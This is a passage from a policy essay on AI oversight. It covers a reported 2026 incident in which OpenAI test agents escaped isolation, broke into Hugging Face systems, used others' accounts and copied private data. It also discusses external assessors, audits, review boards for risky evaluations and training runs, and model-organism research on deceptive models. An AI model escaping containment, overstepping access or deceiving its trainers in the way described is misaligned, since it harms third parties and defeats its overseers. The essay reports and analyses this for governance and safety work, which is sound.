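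Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and some internal data. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four other services during the attack.

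Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring software flagged the activity, and its staff removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. Its public *Security incident disclosure* (2026), released on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose they were. It had found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and datasets its users download.

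The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not yet suspect its own models. On 19 July another alarm flagged unusual activity, this time in OpenAI's systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype.

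OpenAI wrote in that first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alarm, but Hugging Face had published its own account three days before. OpenAI's later technical report is fuller and less flattering, and includes the decision to let the June test continue.

Hugging Face followed with a 23-page report, and Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI was under heavy pressure to publish its own account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to study how the models had behaved, and agreed that both groups would publish their own findings.

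In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have led it to act sooner. It has cut research systems off from most of the internet and expanded the software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation when it already knew what to look for. Its old monitoring had also raised alarms, and in June staff chose not to stop the test despite having one.

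### From "employee-like access" to a pilot

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of these was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessors published it.

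The programme itself came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and check whether OpenAI would detect it. They will examine training, tests and internal use.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Within that run, METR can choose what to investigate.
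- **Transluce**, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models as they train. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This is earlier and deeper access than outsiders usually get. A tester with a week before launch sees a nearly finished model, whereas METR will be able to examine versions saved during training and records of what OpenAI's monitors caught. A year before, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the company's earlier arrangements, which were meant to confirm or add to its own claims about what its models could do and how well its safeguards worked.

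Transluce still has much less access than an OpenAI employee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, writes its own report and will disclose which requests OpenAI turned down, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

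Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendencies in that prototype's successor, the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee but not to the public. The committee could act on them, but Transluce has no power under its terms to stop a test or a training run.

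Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI cannot require Apollo to cut a finding merely because it makes OpenAI look bad.

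Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before a serious conversation with anyone else.

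Lama Ahmad, who runs this work at OpenAI, replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

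Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed and thought the assessors well chosen, but concluded that it did not meet the promise Altman made in September. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, and a company that has just suffered a security failure should be careful about granting access, but those reasons were just as good when Altman made the promise.

The history of the attack partly supports Von Arx. In late May an internal team saw agents reach the internet when they should not have, but the people in charge of incident response did not realize until much later how important the agents' messages were. An assessor who read only formal test results might also have missed this, while one who could read the internal team's messages or have lunch with its members would have had a better chance of noticing it.

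### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, shows what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

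METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it may rise as they improve.

Anthropic also showed METR examples that it left out of the public report, and these made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic, with no way to know it. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing the examples to a critic. But METR was reviewing an argument about models that Anthropic had already built, and its disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to change anything.

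### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

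Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. An employee can break a legitimate secrecy rule while trying to do useful safety work. Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more cautious with the assessors who arrived a month later.

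SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, the federal government, or managers with authority to deal with it. The law does not list outside evaluators like METR among the recipients of these protected reports.

### Auditors and a Standards Authority

The White House has also asked for audits. On 29 September six companies signed its "Accord on Super Intelligence", which calls for internal controls and independent audits. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX owns. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, suggests that the accord is not legally binding.

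In early December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to check its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its December promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit is never completed.

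Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a more permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would certify auditors and set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents. The companies hope to start it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) takes this from a report in The Information, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

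The AI version would be modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, but the law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The companies have not said what powers the AI version would have. Unless the law required developers to join, any that disliked its standards could stay out.

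The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. That September, Bill Gates and others said self-regulation would not be enough.

### From scandal to review, then and now

In some ways, the months since July resemble the history of medical research. In both cases, people inside the institution saw a problem before the public did, and the work continued. The Tuskegee study ran for six years after Peter Buxtun first objected to it. OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. They seem to have misjudged its importance, whereas the officials responsible for Tuskegee understood their study and defended it.

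The AI incident became public much faster because the victim could detect it. The patients in Brooklyn and the men at Tuskegee did not know what their doctors were really doing. Hugging Face had security staff, detailed records and a blog, and it disclosed the incident within days. If an AI system deceived a person or stole their data, that person might never find out.

OpenAI's response was also faster, but weaker. The Public Health Service took about two and a half years after the Brooklyn injections to require committees, and Congress took two years after the Tuskegee story to require them by law. OpenAI had assessors under contract within four months. But the Public Health Service could refuse to fund an experiment that no committee had reviewed, and nobody has similar control over OpenAI's funding. Its assessors can embarrass the company or complain to its board, and the board committee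 can then decide what to do.

In the 1970s, medical organisations fought the plan for a national board. In 2026, by contrast, three of the leading AI companies reportedly wanted federal oversight, but the administration did not provide it. The companies may have had selfish reasons as well as public-spirited ones, since a federal body would also have bound their competitors. In both cases, the reviewers ended up close to the people they were reviewing.

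A better comparison may be the NIH hospital's 1953 committee, which, much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, could only advise. The Public Health Service required something similar of other institutions in 1966, only after a scandal, and Congress made it law in 1974, after a worse one. The victims of those scandals were sick and poor people, and some died. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company lost some data and had to do a great deal of work. The lesser harm may be one reason the attack has so far led to promises and a pilot programme but no new law.

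## Would a review board suit dangerous capability evaluations?

A review board would suit a few dangerous capability evaluations, mainly those in which testers remove a capable model's safeguards, give an agent access to real systems or train a model to do harm. Most other tests don't need one, because running a benchmark endangers almost nobody. If companies needed approval to test a model but not to build or sell it, review could give them a reason to test less and so make the public less safe.

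### Writing the test down first

An IRB needs a protocol to review, and evaluators can write one. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute planned, reviewed and approved their experiments, and drafted the report, before they received the model, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The plan covered how someone might use the model to do harm, the tasks, the scoring and the kinds of claim the results might support. The institute did this to save time and improve quality, but a board could check the same plan for hazards.

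Testers can name many of the hazards beforehand. They know whether they have asked for a version of the model without safeguards, which the institute considered essential for measuring its full abilities. They know whether an agent will have internet access and whether a correct answer to a test question would help someone make a weapon. The institute also warned that evaluators might end up with a riskier system than the one they were given and would need to protect it accordingly.

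A board could set conditions on an evaluation. For a hacking test, it might require that the machines have no route to the internet, that outside experts try to break out of the test environment before the test begins, and that a named person be responsible for stopping the test if an agent leaves that environment.

It is less clear that a board would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI believed the test environment was highly isolated, and board members reading a protocol would probably have believed so too. A stopping rule written in advance by people with no stake in finishing the test might have helped more, because it could have ended the test in June. Instead, after the alarm on 27 June, the people on call decided for themselves that the test could continue. By the end, agents had also got into systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according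 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, could serve as part of a review board's application form. It has 28 criteria for describing benchmarks of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. They cover the threat that the test concerns, how testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other models compare, and what the company concluded. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for also meeting all or most of its other requirements.

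To get full marks on one criterion, a company must state what score would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose that score before running the test. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, and one that scores higher needs further testing. Choosing the score beforehand makes it harder for the company to explain away a bad result.

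*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025, all written before the standard came out: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no report met any of the other seven. For instance, none included a sample question or said concretely what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

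Missing details, such as a test's answer format, can matter. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test that required picking one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as an earlier model, o1. The test's makers later recommended a harder version that requires finding every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, so the easier format had hidden an improvement.

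STREAM also sensibly lets a company leave dangerous details out of its public report if the company shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

But STREAM covers only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. It doesn't cover what could go wrong while the test is running, which would be a board's main concern. Its first version is about automated benchmarks, the tests that least need a board, and leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model. NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models, which was also about automated benchmarks.

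### Tests that change as they run

The surgeon in the electrode trial needs her board's permission before she changes anything, but evaluators make changes constantly. To find the most a model can do, they rewrite its instructions, give it new tools, train it further and look for ways around its safeguards. UK AISI therefore left the final prompts and settings out of its plans and approved only the rules for developing them. A board could similarly approve a range of methods. For example, it could let testers try any wording they liked but require them to get its permission before connecting the model to a new outside service.

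Speed is a harder problem. UK AISI described three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests with more human work took one to two weeks, and the most thorough, which could include an uplift study, took several weeks. A worrying result at one level triggered the next, so testers could not know beforehand whether they would need approval for it. A board that met once a month would take longer to reply than most of these tests take to run, so it would have to approve the whole sequence in advance.

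Experts quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that testing already lags behind the development of new abilities, leaving a growing gap between what testers can show about a model and what it can do. Slow review would delay testing further and widen that gap.

Companies also increasingly use AI agents to write and run the tests. An agent can run dozens of variations overnight without a person choosing any of them, so a board could not rely on a researcher to notice when the work departed from the protocol. Software would have to enforce the conditions, for instance by blocking connections and pausing the run when an agent tries to make one. The agents at OpenAI got around such restrictions, so a person would still have to monitor the alerts.

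### Permission to test but not to sell

The most serious objection to review is that it could discourage the testing it is meant to make safe. Suppose a company has finished a model and suspects it could help a novice make a virus. The company can ask a board for permission to test the model without safeguards, then wait, answer questions and perhaps be refused. Or it can run an exempt benchmark with the safeguards on, get a reassuringly low score and release the model, and no American law would require it to ask anyone's permission.

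The company would then avoid the small risk of running the test, but the model would still have the dangerous ability. Millions of people might use the model before anybody had examined it properly, and one of them might find a way around the safeguards.

Companies already have reasons not to test too thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, since a bad result can oblige them under their own safety frameworks to delay a launch and can later become evidence in a lawsuit. Requiring review would make testing more burdensome. Board members would also have their usual reason for caution, since nobody would blame them for a danger that nobody had looked for. The hospital checklist raised the same problem, because hospitals could adopt it freely but might need approval to study whether it worked.

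Review delays would probably hurt outside testers most. If a non-profit gets a model seven days before launch and the board takes ten days to decide, the model will launch before testing can begin.

The objection is weaker where companies have to test anyway. California makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, and the European code of practice expects them to assess risks during development, so few would respond to review by stopping testing altogether. They would be more likely to run weaker tests, because they write the frameworks themselves and have a lot of freedom in how hard they test. The o3 result shows how much can depend on the format of one exam.

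A bill in Congress, by contrast, treats testing leniently. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would make large developers report certain serious incidents, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The exemption would avoid punishing companies for what they find in a test. It might also have excused OpenAI from reporting the attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu and Moran cited as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

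A review board could exempt routine tests, which would remove most of the burden. Somebody would still have to decide which tests are routine, and a company that classified its own would be tempted to understate their risk, like a biologist who attests that her virus is harmless. Random audits of these classifications would help.

Another option is to review only the riskiest tests. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on biology's long experience of deciding which research is risky. They recommend judging an AI model by what it enables people to do rather than by a list of named pathogens, which would go out of date. They also recommend giving priority to abilities that could lead to a pandemic. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests testing for abilities such as designing hazardous genetic sequences and evading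 the screening meant to catch them.

These help evaluators decide what to test for, but they are poor guides to which tests are dangerous to run. A quiz about pandemic viruses is harmless if the questions stay secret, while the test that got out of OpenAI had nothing to do with biology. A board should sort tests by their set-up: whether the safeguards are off, what the model can reach, and what the testers will have made by the end. Even then, the tests it delayed would often be the most informative.

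The most complete reply is to review development as well. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a safety claim based on tests depends on the assumptions that the testers thought of every way the model could do harm, set tasks at least as easy as the real dangerous acts, and drew out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions, outside experts to review them, and regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

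This would reverse the incentive, since a company that avoided a hard test could not continue building. But Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, especially for models that might act on their own. A regulator that applied their rule strictly might therefore have to stop frontier development now, a far larger step than reviewing tests.

### Four hundred tests in a quarter

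A hypothetical example shows how much time selective review might take. A company runs 400 tests in three months. A member of the board's staff confirms that 380 of them are exempt, spending 15 minutes on each. Another 16 each get a quick review from one board member. The full board of five reviews the last four, which involve models without safeguards or agents near real networks, and each member spends eight hours on each test.

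| Route | Tests | Reviewers' hours per test | Total hours | Wait per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 380 | 0.25 | 95 | None |
| Quick review | 16 | 3 | 48 | 2 working days |
| Full review | 4 | 40 | 160 | 10 working days |

The total is 303 hours, a little over half of one person's working time for the quarter. Sending all 400 tests to the full board would take 16,000 hours, the full-time work of about 31 people.

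The waits add up to 72 working days, an average of less than a fifth of a day per test. But a single wait of ten working days could hold up a launch or use up the whole two weeks that METR had with one OpenAI model in 2025. If the company applied while the model was still in training, the review might cause no delay.

Review of a test pays when

p × s × H > C

where p is the probability that the test would cause serious harm without review, s is the share of that risk that review prevents, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of review, including delay.

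Suppose full review of one test takes 40 hours of reviewers' time at $200 an hour and delays the company by 10 days at $50,000 a day. The review then costs $508,000. If it prevents a fifth of the risk of a $1 billion harm, it is worth the cost when the chance of that harm is above about 1 in 400. If the worst outcome is a $10 million break-in, the chance has to be above 25 percent. But if the company applies early enough to avoid any delay, the review costs only $8,000, and the two thresholds fall to 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 250.

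C should also include the expected loss from tests that companies drop because of review. A test with a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $100 million of damage is worth $10 million. If review creates a one in ten chance that the company drops the test, that adds $1 million to C, twice as much as the delay adds. The $1 billion harm would then need a probability of about 1 in 130 to justify review.

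Nobody has good figures for p or s. Tests of agents do go wrong. According to Axios, the day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it described another incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The harm so far has been modest, though Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that while the attack's immediate consequences were limited, similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The share that review prevents is even harder to guess, since nobody has measured it for medical boards in half a century.

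### How far the comparison with viruses goes

Some AI tests resemble gain-of-function research. In both, researchers make something more dangerous to learn how to defend against it, and an attacker might use what they learn. The United States now bans federal funding for the most dangerous forms of gain-of-function research. A reviewer in either field should ask whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. But the comparison fails in several ways.

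A virus copies itself in anyone who can catch it, but each copy of an AI model needs powerful computers to run, which people can switch off. Theft is therefore a more obvious danger than an epidemic of runaway models, as a thief can copy a stolen model exactly and nobody can recall the copies. A model that is good at hacking is more like a virus, because it could break into the computers it needs.

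Containment also differs, because a germ may drift out through a torn glove, but an AI agent can search for a way out. OpenAI's agents tried one route after another, so barriers that would hold a passive hazard may not hold a capable agent. However, AI researchers can run some tests on machines with no outside connections, and they can record everything an agent does, while virologists have no complete record of where every particle went.

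The biggest difference between dangerous capability evaluations and the bird flu experiments may be whether the danger already exists. Nobody knew of a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets until Fouchier and Kawaoka made one. A tester who switches off a model's safeguards usually reveals an ability the model already had, which a determined user might reach with a jailbreak. If the developer has published the model's files, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the test adds almost no danger. Evaluations are more like the flu experiments when testers train a model until it gains an ability that no available model has.

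### Harmful models made on purpose

A review board also suits research that deliberately makes models behave badly. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study. *Three types of model organism* describes three uses. Some researchers make a fault as hard to find as they can, to test their detection methods. Others make a realistic change to ordinary training and see whether the model goes wrong. A third group tries to build the kind of model it fears, such as one that schemes towards its own goal, which the essay says looks "a bit like gain-of-function research".

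*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Anthropic researchers, argues for such work on the grounds that researchers had almost no strong evidence about whether models would deceive the people training them. A model that deceives well will hide it, so testing a lie detector requires a model already known to be lying.

In one experiment in the essay, researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, and they label each conversation as training or real use. They then reward the model during training for being helpful and harmless. The model can reason in notes hidden from the reward system. After training, the researchers change the label to real use and check whether the hostile behaviour comes back. If it does, the training has taught the model when to behave well without removing the bad goal.

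The essay also gives the opposing argument that a model built to deceive could cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The researchers answered that they would only adjust existing models and not release the results, and that models were too weak to do serious harm. The best models still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive on their own.

That last answer is much less convincing now, because in 2026 agents that nobody had trained to attack anyone broke out of a test and into a real company. A model trained to deceive might have been better at hiding what it did. The essay recommended doing the work early, on the smallest models that could show the fault, and reconsidering the risks later.

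Another objection is that a fix for an artificial fault may not work on a natural one, because the two may differ. The essay's remedy is to produce the same fault in several ways and check which findings hold for all of them.

Defenders of this research can reasonably object to the comparison with viruses because a new pathogen probably will not exist unless somebody makes it, whereas deceptive models may appear by accident as companies train more capable ones. If so, studying a deceptive model in a secure setting would add little danger and could show how to detect others. This argument applies only to faults that are likely to arise anyway, so it would not justify training a capable model to enjoy cruelty.

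A board could be useful for dangerous capability evaluations, because researchers plan the harmful behaviour in advance and can describe it. The board could ask them to use a weaker model or a harmless substitute for the behaviour. For example, to test whether monitors catch sabotage, they could train a model to slip in code that deletes one worthless file. Roy Curtiss's fragile bacteria reduced the risk of genetic engineering experiments in much the same way.

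### Protecting the models themselves

A separate proposal would have a board review experiments for the sake of the AI systems, partly because some models might be able to suffer. People may also someday want to strike a bargain with a model whose goals differ from theirs, and it would have little reason to believe them if researchers had routinely deceived models in experiments. Under practices borrowed from IRBs, researchers might let a model refuse a small share of experiments, watch for signs of distress, and tell it afterwards if they had misled it.

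It is uncertain whether any current model has interests to protect. Requiring a model's consent would also be a problem, because a scheming model could refuse the experiments that would expose it, and many tests work only if the model does not know it is being tested. A board that protected both the public and the model would often have to choose between them, so a different committee should probably review the model's interests. The proposal is tentative, and a voluntary policy inside each company would satisfy it.

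## Would a review board suit training runs?

A review board would suit large training runs better than it suits most tests, because there are few of them and companies plan them well ahead. But a board that only reviewed a run at the start would miss much of the danger, since nobody knows then what the model will be able to do. A closer precedent is medicine's data monitoring board, which examines a trial's results during the trial. The harder problems are deciding which runs need review and getting a company to wait while its rivals carry on.

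### What a board could know at the start

The surgeon in the electrode trial can tell her IRB what she will implant and roughly what it should do. A company planning a training run can describe its data, computers, methods and security, but can only forecast the result.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. Forecasts work best for pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can use "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to what goes into training it, to predict roughly how large an advance a run will bring. They cannot use these laws to predict which skills the model will gain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI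 published its pretraining results in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

Some of the danger also arises before training ends. OpenAI's agents first tried to break out of their environment during training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A board that had approved that run in advance would have needed to review it again by May.

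A company may also use a model internally long before outsiders see it. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic had released.

Large runs are rare enough to review one by one. If six companies each started four a year and a board spent 500 hours on each, the reviews would take 12,000 hours, or a year's work for about six people. By comparison, sending one company's 400 tests to a full board, in the earlier example, would have kept about 31 people busy for a quarter. The reviewers' pay would be a trivial part of the cost of a large run, though a delay might add significantly to that cost.

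### Which runs should a board review?

The simplest trigger for review is the amount of computation. California's law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and the European Union's uses 10^25. A company knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and the many chips and large amount of electricity it needs are hard to hide.

Computation is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that another Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The largest models may still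 have used more. But a board that reviewed only runs above 10^26 operations would have missed most of a leading company's models that year, and it will miss more as training methods improve.

Lowering the threshold would bring in smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs would raise these companies' costs and help richer competitors. He said leading models used about 100 times as much computation, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figure suggests a much smaller gap, since most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the cutoff. Sacks's point about costs would still matter if every run above the cutoff needed a full review.

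OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. In practice, models predict "tokens", which are words or pieces of words, and researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

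loss = −(average of ln p), and perplexity = e^loss

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself named several weaknesses, including that companies are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining.

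Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with ability scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

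| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came largely from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on loss alone could therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

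Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

His remaining objection was that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and that it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

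Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limits if a reasonable third party judged whether companies had kept to them. They expect that people would notice the worst cheating and that the standard could improve over time.

These objections matter less if loss only decides which runs a board looks at. A threshold that triggers review can be less accurate than one that forbids runs, because the board can quickly approve a harmless run. A company might have to apply whenever a run would use more than 10^25 operations, or whenever it expected the finished model to beat its best previously reviewed model on either loss or general ability. Small developers could send in a short form and hear back within days. Because the company would make the forecast, the board would also need the power to review a run that turned out better than expected.

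Kaplan would rather track a model's general ability after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A board can't measure any of these before the model exists, which is a good reason to continue its review after a run begins.

### How medicine watches a trial in progress

A data monitoring board usually consists of doctors and at least one statistician who have no stake in the trial's result. At planned intervals, the board reviews how patients on each treatment are doing. The researchers treating the patients normally do not see these results, so that early findings cannot influence how they care for patients or whom they enrol. The board can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor usually decides.

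In the Women's Health Initiative, an American study, researchers gave about 16,600 women either a combination of hormones or a placebo and planned to follow them for eight and a half years. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the monitoring board recommended stopping because breast cancers among the women on hormones had crossed a limit set in advance, and the overall harms outweighed the benefits. The National Institutes of Health stopped that part of the study. An IRB could not have known this at the start, because the trial was run to find it out.

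Setting the limit in advance keeps hope and fear from influencing the decision. It also deals with the false positives that repeated testing can produce. Researchers often call a result significant if a difference at least that large would occur no more than 5 percent of the time when the treatment did nothing. If they test once, at the end, they have a 5 percent chance of getting a significant result from a drug that has no effect. If they test ten times at evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19 percent, because random variation has ten opportunities to produce one.

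Ten separate trials would give at least one false result about 40 percent of the time. The risk is lower for one trial checked ten times because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks. Statisticians can bring the overall risk back to 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With ten looks, one method requires a result that would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Other methods set a very strict standard early on and loosen it towards the end. Boards often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to declare a treatment a success, since a mistaken success could put a useless drug on the market.

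AI companies already have something like stopping rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some of their safety frameworks connect test results to decisions about development. But a company that writes its own rule, runs the tests and interprets the results has no equivalent of the independent board.

### A plan for one training run

Suppose a company plans 100 days of pretraining and 60 days of reinforcement learning. Before the run begins, the company and the board agree on the plan below. The numbers are illustrative, and a real board would need evidence to choose them.

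| When | What the board examines | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
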